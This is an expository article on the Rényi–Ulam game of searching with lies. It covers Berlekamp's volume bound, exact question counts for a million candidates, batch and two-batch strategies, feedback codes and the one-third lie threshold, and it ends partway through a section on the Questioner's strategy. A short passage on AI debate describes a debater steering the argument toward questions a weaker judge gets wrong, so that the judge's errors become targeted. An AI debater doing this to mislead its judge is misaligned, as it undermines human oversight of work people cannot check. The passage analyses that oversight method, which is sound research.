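# Searching with lies: the Rényi–Ulam game and what it suggests for AI debate judges

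## The game and its rules

The Rényi–Ulam game is a version of Twenty Questions in which some of the answers may be false. One player, the Responder, has an item in mind, and the other, the Questioner, has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Mathematicians have studied the game since the 1960s, partly as a puzzle and partly because the same mathematics applies to sending messages through a channel that garbles some of them.

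The Polish-American mathematician Stanisław Ulam gave the game its best-known form in his 1976 autobiography. One person thinks of a number between one and one million, and another, the Questioner, tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If every answer is true, twenty questions are enough. The Questioner asks whether the number is in the first half-million, then keeps halving the remaining range, and twenty halvings leave a single number because one million is a little less than 2^20. Ulam then asked how many questions it would take if the person answering could lie once or twice. A single lie makes the halving method fail, because the Questioner discards the half that contains the number and then searches the wrong half. If one lie is allowed, the minimum is 25 questions, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short strategy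 that achieves it.

The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi described a similar game fifteen years before Ulam. Rényi (1961), in *On a Problem of Information Theory*, supposed that a given percentage of the answers would be wrong because the person answering misunderstands a question or does not know certain facts. The errors in this version are random and unintended. Rényi later changed the rule so that the answerer may lie a certain number of times. That version came out in Hungarian in 1976, the same year as Ulam's, and in English only in Rényi's *A diary on information theory* (1984). Pelc (2002), in *Searching games with errors*, a survey of the field, found that most of the literature, including his own earlier papers, had credited Ulam alone.

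In most of that literature, "error" and "lie" are also synonyms, although they can do very different amounts of damage. A *lie* is a false answer that the Responder places where it does the most harm, within an agreed limit. A *random error* is a false answer that occurs independently with a fixed probability p.

### What the players must agree on

Before play starts, both players know the set of possible items and the number n of questions. Only the size of the set matters. A *candidate* is an item that may still be the unknown one, and M is the number of candidates at the start. The players must also settle how the Responder may lie, what the Questioner may ask, and how much the Questioner learns before asking again.

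Some limit on lying is necessary, since answers from a Responder who can lie at will carry no information. Four kinds of limit matter most:

- A fixed number: the Responder may lie at most e times in the whole game. This was Ulam's rule.
- A fraction of the whole game: out of n answers, at most fn may be lies. The number f is the *lie fraction*, and both players know it.
- A fraction at every moment: after any number i of answers, at most fi of them may have been lies.
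- Random errors: before each answer a biased coin decides whether the answer will be false. The probability p is below one half, because at exactly one half the answers would be pure noise.

The two rules about fractions differ in how many lies they allow early in the game. Suppose there are 100 questions and the lie fraction is 0.2. If the limit applies only to the whole game, the Responder can lie 20 times, including in all of the first 20 answers. If the limit applies after every answer, the first four answers must be true, and the first 20 can contain at most four lies.

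Adding questions to the game adds only true answers when the number of lies is fixed, but it also allows more lies when the limit is a fraction of the answers. If that fraction is one fifth, doubling the game from 100 questions to 200 raises the Responder's allowance from 20 lies to 40. This is why a large enough fraction can make identification impossible, no matter how many questions the Questioner asks.

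Other versions of the game limit the lies differently. Pelc lists games in which the limit applies to every run of m consecutive answers, games in which the Responder must follow one of an agreed set of patterns, and games with "half-lies", where a "no" may be false but a "yes" is always true. Doerr, Lengler and Steurer, in *The Interval Liar Game*, confine all the lies to a single stretch of k consecutive rounds. They had in mind atmospheric disturbances, which spoil a whole sequence of transmitted bits at once.

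Rényi and Ulam both let the Questioner ask whether the item is in any set of candidates, however irregular. Real tests are seldom so flexible. In Rényi's own applications, an engineer looking for the one faulty component in a machine tests groups of components, and a doctor runs examinations that each narrow the list of possible illnesses, but neither can order a test for an arbitrary group. *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) compares unrestricted questions with two restricted kinds: comparisons ("Is the number less than y?") and questions about a single binary digit of the number.

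The remaining rule concerns timing. In the *adaptive game*, each question may depend on the answers so far. In the *batch game*, the Questioner fixes all the questions before hearing any answer. Rényi (1965), in *On the Theory of Random Search*, makes the same distinction for searches in general, calling a strategy "sequential" if later observations may depend on earlier results and "predetermined" if they may not. When answers can be lies, the batch game is harder for the Questioner, who cannot react to a suspicious answer, and the Responder reads all the questions before deciding which to answer falsely. In intermediate forms, questions come in several batches or answers arrive late. Pelc counts 196 possible combinations of rules, some of which no one has studied.

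### A Responder who never picks an item

The Questioner wants a strategy that is guaranteed to find the item, whatever it is and wherever the lies fall, so it makes no difference whether the Responder really chooses an item at the start. Doerr and colleagues let the Responder leave the choice open and answer in a way that remains consistent with at least one item. If the answers become inconsistent with every item, the Questioner wins.

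The players keep a *lie count* for each candidate, which is the number of answers so far that would be false if that candidate were the unknown item. If at most e lies are allowed, a candidate is ruled out once its lie count exceeds e. The Responder tries to have at least two candidates left at the end.

A small example has four candidates, A to D, and at most one lie. The table gives the lie counts after each answer.

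| Question | Answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A or B? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it A or C? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Is it A? | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second answer rules out D. A, B and C are still possible after the third answer, which was the lie if the item is A. If the item is B, the second answer was the lie, and if it is C, the first was. A "yes" to the third question would have ruled out B and C as well and ended the game, so "no" is the better reply for the Responder. Every later answer must be true, because the one allowed lie has already been used whichever candidate is correct. Two more questions finish the search, for a total of five.

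A Responder who never commits to an item is as good a test of a strategy as one who does. Suppose the game had stopped after the third answer and the Questioner had to name an item. A Responder who had committed to A at the start could have given these three answers, and so could one who had committed to B. Whichever candidate the Questioner names, there is a legitimate game in which that guess is wrong. A strategy therefore works for every item and every permitted set of lies exactly when it beats the Responder who never commits.

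Treating the Responder this way removes the hidden information. Both players can see every lie count, and for any given rules one of them has a winning strategy. Much of the literature calls the Questioner Paul, after the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the Responder Carole, an anagram of "oracle". This argument does not apply to random errors. They can always produce a long run of false answers, however unlikely, so the Questioner can only aim to succeed with high probability.

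### Feedback codes and ordinary codes

An error-correcting code represents messages as strings of bits so that the receiver can recover them even if the channel flips some bits. In a *feedback code*, the sender also learns after each bit whether the receiver got a 0 or a 1. Elwyn Berlekamp, whose 1964 doctoral thesis supplied the main tools for analysing the game, worked on codes of this kind. The usual example is a spacecraft sending messages to Earth. Its transmitter is weak, so noise may corrupt its signals, but the ground station is powerful enough for its replies to arrive intact.

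A winning strategy for the adaptive game turns into a feedback code as follows.

1. The M candidates become M possible messages. The sender knows which message is the right one, and the receiver takes the Questioner's part. Both have a copy of the strategy.
2. The strategy determines the first question. The sender works out the true answer and sends it as one bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. The channel delivers the bit or flips it. A flipped bit is a lie.
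4. The receiver sends back the bit that arrived. There is no need to transmit the next question, because the sender can look up in the strategy what the Questioner would ask after that answer.
5. The sender transmits the true answer to that next question, and so on through n bits. The strategy identifies the item despite e lies, so the receiver recovers the message despite e flipped bits.

The Responder's role has split in two here. The sender supplies the truth and the channel does the lying.

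A feedback code can also be turned into a questioning strategy for the game. In any feedback code, the sender's next bit depends only on the message and the bits that have already arrived. The receiver knows those bits, so before each new one it can sort the messages into those for which the sender would transmit a 1 and those for which it would transmit a 0. "Is the message in the group for 1?" is a legal question in the game, and the next bit is its answer. The length n and the number of errors e are the same in both problems, so any theorem about one also applies to the other. Coding theorists now take this for granted. For example, *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (2022) and *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* (2024) both count research on searching with lies as research on feedback codes.

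Without feedback the sender cannot adjust anything, and each message has one fixed string of n bits. That is an ordinary error-correcting code, and it corresponds to the batch game. Each bit position is a question set in advance, and a candidate's string is the list of true answers for that candidate. For the four candidates above, the Questioner could submit these five questions together: "B or D?" twice, "B or C?" once, and "C or D?" twice. The true answers are then

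- A: 00000
- B: 11100
- C: 00111
- D: 11011

Any two of these strings differ in at least three places. After one lie, the record is one place away from the correct string and at least two places away from each of the others, so the Questioner picks the nearest. In general, correcting e lies requires any two strings to differ in at least 2e + 1 places. If two strings differed in only 2e places, an uncommitted Responder could give half of the disputed answers in favour of each candidate, and both would remain possible with e lies each, even with all the questions fixed in advance.

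With four candidates and one lie, five questions are enough in either game. The two games differ when the number of lies grows with the number of questions.

### What "proportional to log M" means

With no lies, the Questioner needs log₂ M questions, rounded up, because each answer can at best halve the number of candidates. Log₂ M is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to M. It grows slowly, from about 20 for a million candidates to about 40 for a million million.

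The Questioner can win in a number of questions *proportional to log M* if some constant multiple of log₂ M questions is enough, with the same constant for every M. The constant may depend on the lie fraction, and it may be large. If it were 5, a million candidates would take about 100 questions and a million million would take about 200, because squaring the number of candidates only doubles its logarithm. If the number of questions were proportional to M itself, that increase in candidates would multiply it by a million, and searching a large set would take too many questions to be practical, though it would eventually succeed.

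Spencer and Winkler (1992) proved in *Three Thresholds for a Liar* that each set of rules has a *threshold*, a lie fraction below which the Questioner can always win "quickly", meaning in a logarithmic number of questions, and above which the Responder can always prevent a win of any kind. They also proved that the threshold changes with the timing rules.

### Debate between AI systems

AI debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. The judge could not settle the whole question alone but can rule on small parts of it, and in some protocols the debaters narrow their disagreement until they reach such a part. The ruling then works like an answer in the game. It counts for some conclusions and against others, and a wrong ruling, like a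 false answer, counts against the true conclusion. A wrong ruling need not be deliberate. Pelc found it hard to think of a practical case of intentional lies outside wartime, when an enemy might jam communications, and a judge who makes honest mistakes at random would fit Rényi's 1961 version of the game. But the debaters help decide which small questions come up. If one of them can find a question the judge gets wrong and steer the argument there, the result is a *targeted error*. It resembles a lie because a debater who benefits from the wrong outcome has chosen where it occurs, although no rule agreed in advance limits how many such errors the judge can make.

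## The cost of a fixed number of lies

If the Responder may lie at most e times in the whole game, the Questioner can find the truth by asking every question 2e + 1 times and believing the majority. Ulam's 20 questions then become 60 for one lie and 100 for two, but the minimums are 25 and 29. The counting method used to derive these minimums comes from Berlekamp's 1964 thesis, *Block coding with noiseless feedback*.

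### States and volumes

The Questioner has to track how many candidates have each lie count, but it makes no difference which candidates they are. The *state* of the game is the list (x₀, x₁, ..., xₑ), where xᵢ is the number of candidates with lie count i. Play starts at (M, 0, ..., 0), and the Questioner wins when the entries add up to 1.

A question has the form "Is the item in the set A?" It splits each xᵢ into uᵢ candidates inside A and vᵢ candidates outside. A "yes" counts as a lie for every candidate outside A, so those candidates move one place to the right in the list while the ones inside stay put. A "no" does the opposite. The two possible next states are

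- after "yes": (u₀, u₁ + v₀, u₂ + v₁, ..., uₑ + vₑ₋₁)
- after "no": (v₀, v₁ + u₀, v₂ + u₁, ..., vₑ + uₑ₋₁)

Candidates that already had lie count e and receive another lie fall off the end of the list.

A candidate with a low lie count is harder to eliminate than one with a high count, and the *volume* of a state measures this. Suppose k questions remain and a candidate has lie count i. If that candidate is the item, the Responder can tell up to e − i more lies, anywhere among the k answers. The number of ways to do so is C(k,0) + C(k,1) + ... + C(k,e−i), where C(k,j) is the number of ways to choose j things from k. The volume is the sum of these numbers over all remaining candidates. When e = 1, each of the x₀ candidates with lie count 0 contributes k + 1, because the Responder can tell no lie or place one lie in any of k positions. Each of the x₁ candidates with lie count 1 contributes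 1, so the volume is (k + 1)·x₀ + x₁.

Berlekamp proved a conservation law, which is that whatever the Questioner asks, the volumes of the two possible next states add up to the volume of the present one. To see why, take a single candidate and list every sequence of the remaining k answers that would not rule it out. If the next answer in a sequence is true for that candidate, its lie count stays at i, and the rest of the sequence counts toward the volume of one next state. If the next answer is false for it, its lie count rises to i + 1, and the rest of the sequence counts toward the volume of the other. Each sequence therefore counts toward exactly one next state, and summing over all candidates gives the law.

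A limit on the Questioner follows. When no questions remain, each surviving candidate contributes exactly 1, so the final volume is the number of candidates left. At every question, at least one of the two next states has half the present volume or more, and the Responder can give the answer that leads there. After n answers at least 1/2^n of the original volume remains. If the original volume was greater than 2^n, more than one candidate is left and the Questioner has lost. At the start, every one of the M candidates has lie count 0, so a Questioner who can always win in n questions must have

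M · (C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,e)) ≤ 2^n.

This is the *volume bound*. It can also be explained by counting. A Questioner who has found the item also knows which answers were false, so the n answers must identify both the item and the pattern of lies, and there are only 2^n possible sequences of answers. The mathematician Richard Hamming had already found the same inequality for ordinary error-correcting codes. As Pelc points out, Berlekamp's result is stronger because it shows that the limit also applies to a sender with feedback.

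For one lie, the sum in brackets is n + 1. With a million candidates and 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and 2^24 is 16,777,216, so 24 questions are not enough. With 25 questions, the left side is 26 million and 2^25 is 33,554,432, so 25 pass the test. This means that the argument cannot rule out a strategy with 25 questions, but it does not prove that one exists.

### Playing to halve the volume

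The conservation law also suggests how to play. If the Responder always chooses the larger of the two next volumes, the Questioner should ask the question that makes them as equal as possible. In the earlier game with four candidates and one lie, the Questioner split the volume exactly in half three times in a row.

| Questions left | State | Volume | Most the Questioner can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
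| 5 | (4, 0) | 24 | 32 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | (1, 0) or (0, 3) | 3 | 4 |

Each of the first two questions leads to the same state whether the answer is "yes" or "no". After the third, a "yes" ends the game at (1, 0), and a "no" leads to (0, 3), which takes two more questions to resolve, for a total of five. Four questions would not be enough, because the starting volume would be 4 × 5 = 20, which exceeds 2^4 = 16.

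Osthus and Watkinson use the same idea to find one number in a million with 25 questions. They enlarge the set to 2^20, or 1,048,576, numbers, which can only make the game harder for the Questioner. They then write every number in binary and use the first 20 questions to ask for the 20 digits. Exactly one number then agrees with all the answers, and 20 numbers disagree with exactly one answer, so the state is (1, 20). Five questions remain, and the volume is 6 + 20 = 26, within the limit of 32.

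To make the halving exact, the Questioner adds six imaginary candidates with lie count 1, which makes the state (1, 26) and the volume 32. The Questioner then asks about the candidate with lie count 0 together with 11 of the others. A "no" leaves 16 candidates and no more lies, so four halvings finish the search. A "yes" leaves (1, 11), with volume 16 and four questions to go. The Questioner next asks about the candidate with lie count 0 and four others. A "no" leaves eight candidates with no lies to come, and a "yes" leaves (1, 4). From there, the Questioner asks about the same candidate with one other and, after another "yes", about that candidate alone. If that last answer is "no", two candidates remain and the 25th question decides between them.

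### Why odd numbers are awkward

When every entry of the state is even, the Questioner can put half of each group into A. The two next states are then identical and the volume halves exactly. Even if M is a power of two, repeated halving eventually leaves a single candidate with lie count 0, which cannot be split between the two sides.

With k questions left in a game that allows e lies, a candidate with lie count i adds C(k−1, e−i) more to the volume of the state where its lie count stays the same than to the volume of the state where it rises. With four lies allowed and 17 questions left, that difference is C(16,4) = 1,820 for a candidate with lie count 0. The Questioner has to make up the difference by splitting the candidates with higher lie counts unevenly. Those with lie count e, which Osthus and Watkinson call pennies, are the most useful for this because each one shifts the balance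 by only 1. The more lies the game allows, the more kinds of candidate the Questioner has to balance at once, which makes the best question hard to compute.

The game starts with no pennies. With five candidates, one lie and five questions, the volume is 5 × 6 = 30, which is below the limit of 32. But the most even split of five candidates is two and three, and if the Responder says that the item is among the three, the state becomes (3, 2). Its volume is 3 × 5 + 2 = 17, which exceeds the limit of 16 for the four remaining questions, so the Questioner has lost. Five candidates therefore take six questions, even though the volume bound allows five.

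The same calculation works for any odd M with one lie. After the most even split, the larger of the two next states is ((M+1)/2, (M−1)/2). Its volume is half of M(n+1) + (n−1), so the Questioner needs

M(n+1) + (n−1) ≤ 2^n.

In 1987 Pelc proved that this condition is also sufficient, and that for even M the volume bound alone gives the exact number of questions needed. These results solved the one-lie game for sets of every size.

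### Exact answers for one million candidates

With two lies, the sum in the volume bound is 1 + n + n(n−1)/2, which equals (n² + n + 2)/2. If M is a power of two, 2^m, the bound becomes

n² + n + 2 ≤ 2^(n−m+1).

(Pelc's survey prints the exponent as m − n + 1, which must be a misprint, since the right-hand side would then shrink as the number of questions grew.) Jurek Czyzowicz, Daniele Mundici and Pelc proved that 29 questions are the minimum for a million candidates. They also showed that the smallest n satisfying this inequality is the minimum number of questions whenever the number of candidates is a power of two other than 4. Wojciech Guzicki then solved the two-lie game for every M and found that the minimum is always either the volume bound or one more.

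With three lies allowed, Ray Hill and Jehangir Karim, and independently Alberto Negro and Matteo Sereno, found that a set of a million numbers needs 33 questions. Negro and Sereno also solved the game for sets whose size is a power of two. The volume bound is exact for these sets, except those of size 4, 8 and 32, which need one more question. Christian Deppe then solved the three-lie game for sets of every size M. Three is the largest number of lies for which Pelc could report a solution for every set size.

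For Ulam's set, however, the problem is completely solved. *The solution of a problem of Ulam on searching with lies* (Hill, Karim and Berlekamp, 1998) solves it for a set of size 2^20 and every possible number of lies. Pelc credits the same work with the results for exactly one million, except the value for eight lies, which is due to David DesJardins.

| Lies allowed | Questions for 1,000,000 candidates | Questions for 2^20 candidates |
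|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 33 | 33 |
| 4 | 36 | 37 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 43 | 43 |
| 7 | 46 | 46 |
| 8 | 49 | 50 |
| e ≥ 9 | 3e + 26 | 3e + 26 |

The two columns differ at four lies and at eight, although 2^20 is less than 5 per cent larger than a million. In *Solution of Ulam's Problem on Binary Search with Four Lies* (1993), Auletta, Negro and Parlati set out to solve the four-lie game for a million and arrived at 37 questions, using a strategy that first enlarges the set to 2^20. That is the minimum for 2^20, but 36 questions are enough for a million. With 36 questions, the sum in the volume bound is 66,712. Multiplying it by a million gives about 66.7 billion, just under 2^36 (about 68.7 billion), while multiplying it by 2^20 gives almost 70 billion, which is over the limit.

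### What each further lie costs

Finding one candidate among a million takes 20 questions when no lies are allowed. Allowing one lie adds five questions, and the second and third lies add four each. Each further lie adds three or four, and each one after the ninth adds exactly three.

With at least three candidates, each further lie requires at least three more questions. *Binary Search, the Ulam game and Coding Theory*, a blog post that summarises DesJardins's doctoral thesis, gives this rule as the translation bound. If the Questioner can win in N questions (N being at least 3), then N − 3 questions are enough when the Responder has one lie fewer. With two candidates, each extra lie adds only two questions, because the Questioner can ask "Is it the first one?" 2e + 1 times to allow for e lies.

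The translation bound also explains the exceptions among the powers of two. For four candidates and two lies, the volume bound allows seven questions, since 7² + 7 + 2 = 58 is less than 2^6 = 64. But if seven questions were enough with two lies, four would be enough with one lie, and the table above shows that the one-lie game needs five. The minimum with two lies is therefore at least eight, which is the number Czyzowicz, Mundici and Pelc found. The same reasoning explains why sets of 4, 8 and 32 need an extra question with three lies.

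For a million candidates, the volume bound gives the exact minimum number of questions for up to eleven lies. At twelve lies the bound is 61 questions, but the formula 3e + 26, where e is the number of lies, gives 62. The gap then widens, and at a hundred lies the bound is roughly 280 questions while the true minimum is 326.

A different proof of the bound, which Osthus and Watkinson credit to the mathematician Joel Spencer, shows the reason most clearly. Suppose the Responder tosses a fair coin for every answer. Each candidate's lie count then goes up with probability one half, whatever the question. A candidate survives n questions if it collects at most e lies, so the expected number of survivors is M times the probability that n tosses produce at most e heads. This equals the starting volume divided by 2^n. If the expected number is greater than 1, some sequence of tosses leaves at least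 two candidates, so the Questioner has no strategy that always works.

The volume bound requires only that the chance of getting e or fewer heads in n fair coin tosses be at most 1/M. Half of all tosses come up heads on average, so for a fixed M this happens once n is somewhat larger than 2e. As the number of lies grows, the volume bound therefore requires only about two questions per lie. A Responder who plays well can force more. Berlekamp proved that for any fixed set of three or more candidates, the minimum number of questions divided by e tends to 3 as e grows. This ratio corresponds to the limit of one third on the fraction of lies in the adaptive game.

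### Large sets and Spencer's theorem

The cost of a lie looks different when the number of lies is fixed and the set grows. For large n, the sum C(n,0) + ... + C(n,e) is close to n^e/e!, where e! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to e. Taking logarithms in the volume bound gives roughly

n ≈ log₂ M + e · log₂ log₂ M − log₂ e!

The first term is the number of questions needed to find the item when all answers are true. The second is the number of further questions needed to find out which answers were false. Picking out one answer among n takes about log₂ n questions, and n is not much larger than log₂ M. The last term subtracts a small amount because the order in which the lies are listed does not matter.

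Log₂ log₂ M grows extremely slowly, so squaring the number of candidates increases the number of extra questions a lie requires by only one. One lie raises the minimum from 20 questions to 25 for a million candidates, and from 40 to 46 for a million million.

The volume bound can be too low when M is odd or e is large, so it was not obvious that this estimate was reliable in general. In 1992 Spencer proved that it is, for any fixed number of lies. Once n is large enough (how large depends on e), the Questioner can win in n questions exactly when it can ask the first e so that, whatever the answers, the volume is then at most 2^(n−e).

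The number e appears here because a candidate becomes a penny only after e lies against it, so no pennies can exist before the first e questions have been answered. Until then, the Questioner may be unable to make up for an uneven split. Afterwards, a large set has enough pennies for the Questioner to correct any imbalance. With one lie, only the first question might leave an imbalance that the Questioner can't correct, and Spencer's condition becomes the one that Pelc had found for odd M.

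If M is a power of two and at least 2^e, the first e questions can all be exact halvings. So for each fixed e, the volume bound is exact for all but finitely many powers of two. One exception is M = 4 with two lies. For other values of M, Doerr and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the Questioner can handle up to 2^n/(C(n,0) + ... + C(n,e)) candidates, to within a factor that tends to 1 as n grows.

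The widening gap for a million candidates is consistent with Spencer's theorem, which holds the number of lies e fixed while the number of questions grows. The theorem does not cover a set of fixed size with an increasing number of lies.

### When the questions come in batches

All these results are for the adaptive game. In the batch game, the Questioner needs an ordinary error-correcting code. The volume bound still applies, but codes that reach it do not always exist.

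With one lie, asking the questions in a batch instead of adaptively makes little difference. Adaptive questioning can handle 21 candidates in eight questions, since 21 × 9 + 7 = 196 is less than 2^8 = 256, while a batch needs nine. Twenty-one is the smallest number of candidates for which the two games require different numbers of questions. With eight questions, the adaptive game can handle up to 28 candidates and the batch game up to 20. Pelc cites a result of the mathematician Ivan Niven that, with one lie, a batch needs at most one extra question for a set of any size.

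When the number of candidates is a power of two and one lie is allowed, asking all the questions in a batch takes no more questions than asking them one at a time. Andrew Krieger states in a note that with 2^m candidates, r questions beyond the usual m are enough when m + r is less than 2^r. For m = 20, the smallest such r is 5, so the total is again 25.

The website Theorem of the Day has a worked example with 16 numbers and seven questions, all asked in advance. The volume bound is met exactly, since 16 × 8 = 2^7. The method uses the Fano plane, an arrangement of seven points in seven lines, with three points on each line and exactly one line through any two points. Each question corresponds to a point. When all the answers are true, the points with the answer "yes" are either none, all seven, the three points of a line, or the four points left over when a line is removed. Those are 16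 patterns, one for each number. A single lie spoils the pattern in a way that shows where it is:

- One "yes" is itself the lie.
- If there are two, the lie is at the third point on the line through them.
- If there are three that do not form a line, then three of the four "no" points do, and the lie is at the fourth.

With more than three "yes" answers, the same rules work with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

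Little of this carries over to two lies. For many values of m, no one knows the length of the shortest code that has 2^m words and corrects two errors, so the batch game remains unsolved in cases where the adaptive game has been completely solved.

Letting the Questioner look at the answers once, between two batches of questions, removes most of the difficulty. Pelc reports that Ferdinando Cicalese and Mundici found that, with two lies and two batches, the minimum number of questions for a set of 2^m candidates is the same as in the fully adaptive game. Except for sets of 4 and 16, the first batch can be the m questions about binary digits. For 2^20 candidates, the Questioner asks for all 20 digits at once, reads the answers, and then asks nine more questions together, for the usual total of 29. Cicalese, Mundici and Ugo Vaccaro extended this result to any fixed number of lies, for large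 enough powers of two.

The digit questions work well as a first batch because the state that follows them is always the same. Exactly one candidate agrees with all m answers, m candidates disagree with one answer, C(m,2) disagree with two, and so on. The Responder can influence which candidates fall into each group but not the size of each group, so the Questioner gains nothing by reacting to individual answers during this batch. A doctor who can run many tests in parallel but has to wait for the laboratory would do as well with two rounds of tests as with one test at a time.

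Ellis and Nyman (2009), in *Two-batch liar games on a general bounded channel*, proved a version that covers sets of any size and other restrictions on lying. As n grows, two batches can handle almost as many candidates as the volume bound permits, and the length of the second batch only has to grow slightly faster than (ln n)^(3/2). The agreed rules may also limit which kinds of lie can follow one another. Ellis and Nyman found that, for large n, the only thing that matters about these rules is how many lie sequences of the maximum length they allow. Suppose the Responder may lie twice, but both lies must be a false "yes" or both a false "no", and the Questioner does not know which. This allows two of the four possible sequences, so the Questioner can search a set about twice as large as without this rule, using the same number of questions.

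## Why adaptive questioning fails once a third of the answers may be lies

When the Responder may lie in up to a fraction f of the answers, at any point in the game, each extra question also allows more lies. Once f reaches one third, the number of allowed lies grows so fast that extra questions stop helping. Berlekamp found this limit in his 1964 thesis. Braverman, Efremenko and Zhang, in *Round-vs-Resilience Tradeoffs for Binary Feedback Channels*, credit him with showing that feedback raises the limit for codes from one quarter to one third. Spencer and Winkler later proved the same limit for the game.

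### Two candidates and three

With two candidates, A and B, the only useful question is "Is it A?" The Questioner asks it n times and accepts the majority answer. If fewer than half of the answers can be lies, the majority is right. In a game of 100 questions with 49 lies, for example, 51 answers are true. If half can be lies and n is even, the Responder can say "yes" and "no" equally often, and neither candidate is ruled out. For a larger set, the Questioner could number the candidates and repeat a question about each binary digit, but keeping lies below half of all answers would no longer guarantee success, because the Responder can use all the lies on a single digit.

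With three candidates, A, B and C, every question puts at least two of them on the same side. The Responder gives the answer that is true for the larger side, so at most one candidate's lie count goes up. After n questions, the three lie counts add up to at most n, and their average is at most n/3. With two candidates, each question that separates them also adds one lie to the total, but the total is divided by two, so the average can reach n/2.

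If the lies were spread evenly, each of the three candidates would have n/3 lies, and with f at one third the Questioner could not rule out any of them. Having more than three candidates does not help the Questioner, because the Responder can pick any three before the game starts and ignore the others.

### Why averaging is not enough

An average of n/3 lies per candidate guarantees only that the lowest lie count is at most n/3. The Responder needs two survivors, so the second-lowest count must also be within the limit, and the Questioner can spread the lies unevenly to prevent that. If the Questioner alternates between "Is it B?" and "Is it C?", a Responder who always favours the larger side answers "no" every time. B and C then collect n/2 lies each and A collects none, so only A survives even though the average is still n/3.

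*List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback*, by Meghal Gupta and Rachel Yun Zhang, contains a proof that adaptive questioning fails once a third of the answers may be lies. Each candidate has a counter on a number line, which starts at 0 and marks the candidate's lie count. For each question, the Questioner divides the counters into two groups, and the Responder chooses one group to move up a step. The Responder wins if at least two counters finish at or below fn, the maximum number of lies allowed.

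Take three counters, f = 1/3 and a number of questions n that is a multiple of 3. The Responder plays as follows.

1. While the second-lowest counter is below n/3, move the smaller group.
2. When the second-lowest counter reaches n/3, stop moving it. From then on, always move the group that does not contain it.

Suppose the switch comes after T questions, and let a be the position of the lowest counter at that moment. The second-lowest counter is at n/3, and the highest is at n/3 or above. Each answer so far has moved at most one counter, so the three positions add up to T or less. Therefore

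a + n/3 + n/3 ≤ T, or a ≤ T − 2n/3.

There are n − T questions left. Even if the lowest counter moves at every one of them, it finishes no higher than

(T − 2n/3) + (n − T) = n/3.

The counter that the Responder protects also finishes at n/3, so two candidates survive. If the switch never happens, the second-lowest counter finishes below n/3, so two candidates survive in that case too.

T cancels out of the calculation, so the Questioner gains nothing by forcing the switch early or late. When the second-lowest counter has moved too fast, the lowest is just far enough behind to absorb a lie at every remaining question. The proof also makes no assumption about the questions, so the Responder wins even if the Questioner can ask about any set of candidates and base each question on every earlier answer.

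### A game of nine questions

With nine questions and f = 1/3, the Responder may lie three times. Here the Questioner tries to make as many lies as possible count against B and C.

| Question | Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it B? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Is it C? | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Is it B? | No | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4. Is it C? | No | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Is it B? | No | 0 | 3 | 2 |
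| 6. Is it C? | No | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7. Is it B? | Yes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 8. Is it A? | No | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 9. Is it A? | No | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The second-lowest lie count reaches 3 after the sixth answer, so the Responder starts choosing answers that keep B possible. The seventh answer rules out C, and the last two raise A's lie count to three. B also finishes with three lies, so the Questioner can't tell whether A or B is correct. If the Responder hadn't changed strategy, it would have kept answering "no" to "Is it B?" and "Is it C?", which would have ruled out both by the eighth question.

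The Questioner could have won if the Responder had been allowed one fewer lie. Eight questions are enough to find the right one of four candidates when the Responder may lie twice, so they are also enough for three candidates.

The Responder can also switch at a different moment. In *Communication with Partial Noiseless Feedback* (Haeupler, Kamath and Velingker, 2015), the Responder contradicts the odd one out until some candidate has n/3 lies, and then gives that candidate up. From then on, whenever a question separates the other two, the Responder contradicts the one with fewer lies. If the Responder gives up a candidate after T questions, the other two have at most T − n/3 lies between them. Each of the remaining n − T answers adds at most one lie to that total, so they finish with at most 2n/3 between them, and evening out the lies keeps each at or below n/3. In the game above, this Responder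 would give up B after the fifth answer and keep A and C.

### Very small sets at exactly one third

Both proofs work for three candidates when n is a multiple of 3. For other values of n, the Questioner can sometimes win because the number of allowed lies is rounded down. With two questions, the limit rounds down to zero lies, and two true answers are enough to find one of four candidates. With five questions, one lie is allowed, and the Questioner can still find one of four candidates, as in the example with A to D. The same is true with eight questions and two lies. Haeupler and colleagues state their theorem for any set of at least three candidates, which is slightly too broad unless n is a multiple of 3.

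Dhagat and colleagues give the full statement of the Spencer–Winkler theorem, in which the Responder wins at f = 1/3 or above whenever M is at least 5, so the exceptions all have fewer than five candidates. The translation bound, by which each further lie requires at least three more questions, explains the cut-off. Finding one of five candidates takes three questions if all the answers are true, so with e lies it takes at least 3e + 3. But a game of 3e + 3 questions allows e + 1 lies, one more than the Questioner can handle. Four candidates take only two questions without lies, so the minimum from the bound is 3e + 2, and a game of that length allows only e lies.

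Gupta and Zhang avoid the rounding problem by starting with at least 24 candidates. For each of the first three questions, the Responder gives the answer that favours the side with more candidates at lie count 0. This leaves at least 12, then 6, then 3 such candidates. The Responder then plays the three-counter game on these three with n − 3 questions, and the three questions already played make up for any rounding. They also extend the method to a Questioner who may name a short list of candidates instead of one.

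### The Questioner's strategy below one third

In Spencer and Winkler's strategy, the Questioner lines up the candidates in order of lie count, lowest first, with ties in any order, and numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The Questioner then asks whether the item is one of the odd-numbered candidates, reorders and renumbers them after the answer, and repeats.

Any reply counts as a lie for one candidate in every neighbouring pair, so the Responder can no longer choose a reply that counts against only the smaller side. Among the lowest three candidates, the reply counts as a lie either for numbers 1 and 3 or for number 2.

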